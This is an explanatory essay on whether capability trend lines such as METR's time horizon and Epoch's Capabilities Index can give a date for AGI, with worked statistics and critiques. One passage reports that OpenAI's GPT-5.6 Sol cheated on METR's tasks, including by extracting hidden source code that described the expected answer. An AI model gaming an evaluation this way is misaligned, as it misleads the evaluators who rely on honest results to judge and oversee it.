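# Can capability trends give a date for artificial general intelligence? Trend extrapolation and the problem of a common scale for humans and machines

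## How a line on a graph becomes a date for AGI

Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use the same procedure. A forecaster plots past values of some measure of AI capability against time, fits a line to them, and extends the line to a level labelled "human-level". The forecast is the year when the line reaches that level. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models largely drafted and people checked, calls this method empirical trend extrapolation and places it alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

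AGI is an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. These are working definitions, and there are others for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight, and the dates for different definitions can differ by decades.

### Doublings and straight lines

Much of the data for capability trends comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020 and that several models had passed 86% by 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. A trend line through such scores soon has to stop rising, since no system can score above 100%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when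 the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can project the test scores of the AI systems of 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them.

A forecaster who wants a long trend line looks for a quantity with no upper limit. Computing power is the oldest choice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, cites an early finding that the computation used to train AI systems doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

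Growth of this sort is exponential, which means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is called its doubling time. A mathematics report in Inference compares exponential and linear growth using two series that start at 1. After ten steps, the series that adds ten each time reaches 101, while the series that doubles each time reaches 1,024.

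On an ordinary graph the doubling series lies almost flat and then shoots up. A logarithmic axis spaces its marks differently, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at equal intervals. Each doubling now lifts the series by the same distance, about 0.3 of the gap between two marks, and ten doublings lift it by three gaps. An equal rise in every equal step of time is a straight line. In symbols, a quantity that starts at $a$ and doubles every $T$ months stands at $a \cdot 2^{t/T}$ after $t$ months, and the logarithm of that is

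$$\log a + \frac{\log 2}{T}\,t,$$

which rises in proportion to $t$. The slope contains the doubling time upside down, as *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives a rule of thumb for getting from percentages to doublings: divide 72 by the percentage growth per period. Something that grows 10% a month doubles in about seven months.

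With this much in hand it is possible to redo a real forecast on the back of an envelope. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers organisation updated in October 2026, uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI system completes with a stated probability. The best models then managed tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, and the horizon was doubling about every four months. The article extends this to monthlong tasks in 2028. To check it, take a working month as 167 hours. That is 56 times three hours, or 5.8 doublings, and 5.8 doublings at four months each take 23 months, which from September 2026 leads to August 2028. The general rule is

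$$\text{waiting time} = T \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{present value}}\right).$$

### Graphs that a reader will have met

Four families of graph put this reasoning, or something like it, before the public.

Some forecasters plot computing power as a rising line and mark on the vertical axis how much an animal or human brain is thought to have. Sarma and colleagues consider Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model the most influential framework built on such comparisons. Its median estimate for the arrival of AGI was around 2050.

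Another widely copied drawing shows intelligence as a staircase from ant to chimpanzee to Einstein, with AI rising past the top step. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, objects that humans and AI can't be placed on a single scale.

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects another jump of the same size and calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", though he acknowledges that the comparison with people is "difficult and flawed".

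The most recent graphs show curves fitted to test results. The best known plots METR's time horizon, and the other main one plots the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks.

### What has to hold before the date means anything

To get a date for AGI from a trend, a forecaster needs an axis that measures capability, a curve that keeps its shape for as long as it is extended, and a threshold on the axis that marks the arrival of AGI. Any of these can fail separately, which is easiest to see in examples from outside AI.

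Suppose a girl is 102 cm tall on her fourth birthday and 138 cm on her tenth, having grown a steady 6 cm a year. Her father wants to predict when she will be an adult. He decides that a grown woman is about 165 cm tall, extends the trend, and concludes that his daughter will be an adult at fourteen and a half.

His method works for some questions. If a fairground ride admits children from 140 cm, she can expect to ride it in about four months, because the rule is about height, the threshold is exact, and ten-year-olds rarely stop growing suddenly. If he asks when she will reach 180 cm, centimetres are still the right unit and the threshold is still exact, but growth slows in the teens and she will probably never get there. If he asks when she will be "tall", the line may stay accurate for another year or two, but nobody has defined what height counts as tall. And if he asks when she will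 be grown up, she may reach 165 cm on schedule and still be a schoolgirl, because centimetres do not measure maturity.

Forecasts of AI run into each of these problems, starting with the axis. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a trend with a seven-month doubling time and projects AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The arithmetic is about right, since seven years allow twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold increase. But the underlying graph projects the difficulty of the tasks that models complete with 80% success. Even if the trend continued exactly, it would be unclear whether a system 5,000 times further up this axis is 5,000 times more capable, or what that would mean. The paper also cautions that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

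An axis can also leave out the ability that matters. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives a historical example. From a chart of test scores in 2013, one might have estimated speech recognition for 2015, but nothing on the chart foreshadowed the rise in reading comprehension after 2016. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues more generally that extending past scores works fairly well for tasks that AI systems already perform at some minimal level, but much less well for tasks they cannot yet do at all. It also argues that most of the future economic gains lie in the second kind of task, so a forecaster who only extrapolates would underestimate the gains.

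The curve is the condition that people argue about most. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Even a forecaster who trusts the trend may expect it to hold only for a limited time. 80,000 Hours expects the growth of computing power for AI to start slowing after about 2028, and considers it possible that a shortage of chip-making machines will cut that growth from the recent three- to fivefold a year to about 50% a year. Trends can also speed up. METR's horizon was doubling every seven months before 2024 and has since been doubling about every four, so a forecaster still relying on the older rate would predict dates that are too late.

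A fitted trend line can give a date for AGI only after someone decides what score counts as AGI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score and finds that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. In what the paper calls a naive forecast, three more years at that rate add 1.65 units and bring the score to about 4.4 by October 2028. This forecast predicts the score on a chosen date, not the date AGI will arrive.

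80,000 Hours does set a threshold in a second forecast, which uses revenue. The leading AI companies take in about $100 billion a year, a figure that has more than tripled annually for over four years and will reach $10 trillion around 2030 if that growth continues. The article assumes that systems earning that much would be close to AGI. A note explains that $100 trillion, nearly the output of the whole world, seems too high and $1 trillion seems too low, so $10 trillion is a figure in between. This choice is openly rough, but when revenue triples every year, a threshold wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about two years. The imprecision therefore matters little, provided that the growth lasts and revenue is a fair measure of progress toward AGI.

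### Those who trust the lines and those who ask about the height

People who work with these graphs fall roughly into two camps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls those who trust the lines "extrapolators." They argue that steady trend lines have repeatedly been more accurate than expert intuition.

Their favourite example is a 2021 forecasting contest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and that many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and models reached 67.5%.

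Predictions that a curve was about to flatten have also fared badly. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. United Nations demographers kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept projecting that new solar power would do the same, but both trends continued. Early in 2026, a team at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's exponential was an S-curve close to its plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and the Foundation for American Innovation says these were still on the exponential. One sceptic who had attacked straight-line arguments in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* later added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the post.

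This record is good evidence against betting on an immediate plateau, but weaker evidence for the reliability of the trend lines. The researchers who built the MATH benchmark were pessimistic because they had extended a trend. Situational Awareness reports that they judged bigger models and budgets to be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continued. Within a year, the best score had risen from about 5% to 50%, which counts against trend extrapolation as well as intuition.

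Forecasters sometimes guess far too low, but not always. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* does not claim that exponentials last for ever. Its advice is for the case in which nobody understands the process well enough to say when it will stop, and there it falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Counting from 2019, AI's present run is seven years old. The median guess is then another seven, and the chance that it ends within two is 2 in 9, or 22%. (The essay itself wonders what the underlying probability distribution could even mean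 in the case of AI.)

The other camp can accept nearly all of this. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*, under the heading *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that a line which has been steady for many years often stays steady for another year or two. But they argue that the line doesn't show in advance what a model at a given height will be able to do. For example, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, falls smoothly as models improve, but nobody could have said beforehand which perplexity goes with which standard of chess. People had to run the model and find out. They hold that the same is true of the levels that matter most, including the level at which AI becomes able to kill everyone.

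The two camps are therefore arguing about different conditions much of the time. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* opens with a graph of AI capabilities on which one level is marked "High", and the rest discusses whether the curve will reach that level. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask who drew the mark and on what evidence.

Extrapolators can reply by choosing an axis whose heights already describe human work. "A task that takes an engineer a month" is far more meaningful to an employer than "a perplexity of 2". An 80,000 Hours article relies on this when it suggests that a model able to do monthlong tasks on METR's tests may be close to a human machine-learning engineer in productivity. The article also warns that most office jobs are not lists of cleanly defined tasks, and that AI systems do worse on messy work that depends on a lot of context. It concludes that a model able to do yearlong coding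 tasks would be close to AGI but not quite there. That last judgement depends on what one thinks the rest of a job consists of, not on the fitted line.

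## How the two main capability curves are built

The forecast of monthlong coding tasks in 2028 is based on METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability in hours of human work. The other main curve, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has no such unit. METR and Epoch AI both start with each model's results on a collection of tests and use closely related statistics to reduce them to one number per model.

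### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR combined three collections of tasks because no single benchmark had questions both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One collection has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the hard end, is a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A larger collection called HCAST supplies most of the rest. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program marks every answer as a pass or a fail.

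Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the long tasks, which is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates when the payments arrive out of order, from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and METR's data list a human time of 23 hours 37 minutes for the task.

To measure these times, METR hires people to do the tasks. They are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its results. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people attempt a typical task.

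METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, multiplying the $n$ times together and taking the $n$th root. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes because the slowest person pulls it up. When a task has no usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

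Next, each AI system attempts each task, usually six to eight times. How long it takes doesn't matter. METR ends up with a success rate for every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The curve is a logistic one, which is easiest to write in terms of odds. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, its odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t),$$

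where $t$ is the human time for the task. METR chooses $h$ and $b$ separately for each AI system, so as to make the observed passes and failures as probable as possible. When $t$ equals $h$, the right-hand side is zero, the odds are even, and $p$ is 50%. So $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $b$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

For example, a system might have a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.7. (The slope is illustrative, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 on its software tasks.) A 15-minute task is four halvings below 240 minutes, so the log-odds of success are $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ and the predicted success rate is about 94%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above, so the log-odds are −1.4 and the predicted success rate is about 20%. An 80% success rate means odds of four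 to one, or log-odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives just under two halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 61 minutes.

To put an interval around $h$, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its data (first groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts), refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates. Neither the estimate of $h$ nor its interval uses the AI system's release date, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth on METR's chart is an empirical finding and not an assumption of the method.

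A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems usually finish much faster, so the figure does not show how long a system can work alone. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at how the system did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

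### The readings and their ceiling

The first five readings below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). They predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026, but the reading for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | before |
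| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | after |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which also quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours".

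The correction concerned a term in the fit that penalised steep slopes. Alexander Barry of METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, and that removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A curve that is too shallow can overstate a strong model's horizon. If a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks, and METR has few tasks much longer than that, the 50% point depends on how fast the curve falls beyond four hours. With a slope of 0.7 it is at about nine hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it is at more than seventeen.

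The same mechanism produces a stranger result. Barry took the record of Opus 4.6 and changed it so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, where in fact it had made a few slips. On this better record, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The slips on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and so pushing the 50% point outward. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as one would hope.)

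A small group of tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. When Barry left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few RE-Bench problems on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. He takes the drop to show how noisy the measure is. METR's own change of task suite in January had effects of similar size, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of a later GPT-4 version by 57%.

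To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and it has been running out of them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none above 30 hours, and only five of them have human timings. METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report, and since May it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

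The formula shows why. Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 41% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should pass 51%. METR would have to tell these two models apart on a handful of very long tasks, most of which no human tester has completed under timed conditions.

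METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into this ceiling, and cheating complicated the result. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. If the cheating attempts count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

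METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't then cite the judgement as new evidence for the trend.

METR has since extended its tasks. It published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work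 that called for judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. All the horizons in the table predate this update.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has no human times to work with. It starts from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of the tests. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and assumes that

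$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability $C$ equals the benchmark's difficulty $D$ scores 50%. The further $C$ rises above $D$, the closer the score gets to 100%, and $a$ determines how quickly. This is item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses in a single fit, which lets it compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have $a = 1$. One model takes both and scores 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 0.85 below that of the hard one. An older model has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 70%, which puts it 1.35 units below the first model.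 A newer model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 60%, which puts it 1.25 units above the first model. The newer model is therefore 2.6 units ahead of the older one. Real scores are never this consistent, so Epoch chooses the values that match all of them as closely as possible.

Because the scores depend on one another, a new test result can slightly shift those of older models. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's figures and 142.7 in a later one. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives 125.8 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 142.3 for o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra puts that model at 167.

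The zero and unit of this scale are conventions. The formula uses only the difference $C - D$, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying them all by ten, if every $a$ is divided by ten. The three models in the example could equally be placed at −1.35, 0 and 1.25 or at 86.5, 100 and 112.5. Epoch's own publications use different scales. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, while on the ECI they have recently gained about 15 points a year.

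The ratio between two scores depends on where Epoch set the zero, so it doesn't show how many times more capable one model is than another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is about 1.33 times GPT-4's 125.8. If Epoch had set the zero a hundred points higher, the scores would be 67 and 25.8, and the ratio would be 2.6.

The ratio of two score differences stays the same if the scale's zero and unit change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports such a ratio from METR, based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Comparing the two rates still requires assuming that a point means as much at the top of the scale as lower down.

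Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice between the two curves as a trade-off. Epoch can pool many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its score to anything outside them, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. METR ties its score to human working time, which everyone understands, but it can only use tasks for which it has human times. Its score is also only as reliable as the link between the score and human working time.

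### What the hours measure

In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the main people behind the original paper, lists what he thinks readers get wrong and warns that the figure is imprecise. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on its older suite, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

He also warns that horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on these tasks. An AI system's time horizon therefore depends on which tasks are used to measure it.

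Even within software, a 50% success rate is often too low to be useful to an employer. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model (about two and a half minutes for the four-hour example), but METR can't check it. Kwa estimates that a check would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty, because a benchmark with 2% broken tasks would put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

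New figures suggest how large the gap to everyday work might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If a 50% horizon exists for this work, it is around two hours, whereas METR's chart had already passed twelve hours by then. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

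Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR's testers start each task without prior context, and METR says their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so a job that takes one of them three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. That would make OpenAI's three-hour tasks harder than METR's. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because success rates on OpenAI's tasks also varied widely by type, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

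Human time may also not track difficulty for an AI system, even on METR's own tasks. METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, and related human time to difficulty with a curve that could bend to fit the data.

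It turned out close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI system. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and so cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had held back, and the curves predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures.

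The correction has a limited practical effect. It changes horizons most for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons are 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The reanalysis also gives each AI system an ability score, which is of the same type as Epoch's $C$ and is not measured in hours. Oddly, once shifted and rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly on the logarithmic scale ($R^2 = 0.996$), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do.

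On one reading, METR's chart has always measured general ability on its task suite, and the hours on the vertical axis are labels that fit well in some places and poorly in others. Nguyen and Fithian think the measurements are valuable either way. They add that nobody knows the curve's shape beyond the present tasks, where it could flatten again or steepen.

The human times are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times will tend to be too high, so the errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale. His simulations suggest that correcting for this might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though he puts little weight on the exact figure.

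Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and says it is hard to name anything substantive that the benchmark shows. His first objection is that the tasks are contrived. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a program must be able to score the answer, no other people or systems are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and a mistake rarely has serious consequences. His second objection is that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

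METR's results page and Kwa's note address both points without naming him, and they largely agree with him about the tasks. METR grants that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and Kwa adds that AI companies can train on any task a program can grade. The 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* illustrates that danger. It counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the suite at the time. Most of the HCAST tasks of roughly that length are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which test skills that OpenAI has publicly said it targets.

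METR has a stronger defence of its human sample. Kwa grants that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that different conventions for human times could move a horizon by more than 25%. But the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a systematic error in the timings would barely affect how fast the line rises. This argument supports the growth rate over many years much better than it supports any single horizon estimate, and it is weaker for recent progress. Kwa cites his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so if METR consistently misjudges their length, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

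### The human testers' own horizon

Applying METR's method to its human testers gives them a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though a competent programmer usually finishes a job that takes a week. A time horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean "as good as a person for four hours".

The explanation is mostly that METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only, using the geometric mean of their times. Suppose four professionals attempt a task. Two finish, in two hours and in four and a half, and the other two give up or run out of time. METR records a three-hour task, although half of the professionals failed it. Longer tasks give people more chances to make a mistake, lose patience or hit the eight-hour limit. With an illustrative slope of 0.7, testers with a 90-minute horizon would complete only about 16% of tasks labelled eight hours.

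Many of those failures had little to do with ability. The testers worked on unfamiliar problems and earned bonuses for speed as well as success, so it made sense to give up on tasks that looked hopeless. Kwa says that METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He notes that METR could instead treat a failure after five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. That would raise the estimated task lengths, and with them the horizons of AI systems.

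The figure of an hour and a half is therefore a poor estimate of what professionals can do, but it rules out the simple reading of the chart. By METR's January figures, o3 already had a longer horizon than the people who supplied the human times, yet hardly anyone would have called o3 the equal of a software engineer. An employer can infer only that an AI system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on self-contained tasks that a capable newcomer, *when successful*, completes in about four hours.

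*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI system is as reliable as the human testers, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Progress looks much steeper on this measure than on METR's, because a system that matched people at every length would have no finite horizon. But the comparison is only as fair as the human success rates, which count testers as failing when they gave up on tasks they could have finished with more time and a reason to continue.

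## Whether equal steps on the axis are equal gains in capability

The same AI systems can appear to improve steadily, ever faster or ever more slowly, depending on how one converts test results into a number. Epoch's index has risen in nearly straight lines, while METR's time horizon, plotted in hours on a linear scale, rises ever more steeply. To judge whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, one needs to know how much of the curve's shape comes from the AI systems and how much from the conversion.

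### Three kinds of scale

Suppose the temperature at noon is 10°C on Monday, 15°C on Tuesday and 25°C on Wednesday. Someone without a thermometer can still rank the days from coolest to warmest. This ranking is an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the days, so the numbers 1, 2 and 50 describe them as well as 1, 2 and 3.

Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal differences in temperature, so we can tell from the readings that the second rise was twice the first. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 59 and 77. But ratios of readings depend on where the scale puts its zero, as with Epoch's scores. Measuring how many times hotter Wednesday was than Monday requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, Wednesday was about 5% hotter.

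Claims about AI also require different kinds of scale. "This model is better than last year's" needs only an ordinal scale. "Models are improving faster than before" and "progress is slowing" need an interval scale, because they compare differences. "Twice as good" needs a ratio scale. "Exponential" needs only an interval scale if it means that each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's, but it needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero, if it means that capability itself doubles every few months.

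If equal steps on the axis are not equal gains in capability, the shape of a trend depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a company releases one model a year and the models score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring the scores makes progress accelerate (1, 4, 9, 16), and taking their square roots makes it slow (1, 1.41, 1.73, 2). All three sets of scores rank the models in the same order.

### Why benchmarks may give only an order

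Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI measurement is in this position. He starts from the premise that claims that progress is exponential or has hit a wall are about the size of gains, so they need an axis on which equal steps represent equal gains.

He then argues that benchmark scores only rank systems by ability. Scores do measure correct answers on a ratio scale, since 20 correct answers are twice as many as 10. But people care about the ability behind the answers, which could rise with the score along a curve of almost any shape. An autopilot that copes with 99% of situations is about as useless as one that copes with 90%, because its usefulness depends on the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a major scientific discovery in 1% of its attempts would already be transformative, and reaching 2% would add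 comparatively little.

Epoch builds the ECI by fitting a statistical model instead of averaging raw scores, but Lewis argues that the equal steps come from the logistic curve that the model assumes. On a benchmark with steepness 1, a rise from 50% to 73% is one unit on that curve, and so is a rise from 88% to 95%. Nobody has measured these two gains and found them equal. Similarly, the IQ gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because test designers spread people's ranks along a bell curve and set the standard deviation at 15 points.

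As Lewis notes, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% in place of the curve. The two versions fit the data about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. But on the straight line, going from 50% to 73% is a gain more than three times as large as going from 88% to 95%.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would shift individual models without changing the overall shape of the chart. Plotting only each model's rank, without the distances between models, gives much the same picture (ECI scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97). But ranks are an obviously bad axis, because the top rank would rise by one if a company saved up its progress for one big release and by a hundred if it released the same progress as a hundred small upgrades.

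His more serious objection is that Epoch assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. It is hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, any order-preserving transformation of capability fits the data just as well, because the curves can change shape to compensate.

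One such transformation doesn't even need odd-looking curves. Let $C' = e^{C}$ for every model and $D' = e^{D}$ for every benchmark. Epoch's formula then becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+\left(D'/C'\right)^{a}},$$

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But if the best models gain a steady amount of $C$ each year, they multiply their $C'$ by a constant factor each year. Progress is linear in $C$ and exponential in $C'$, and no benchmark result could show which of them is capability.

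In its notes on the index, Epoch AI instead describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, but a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress.

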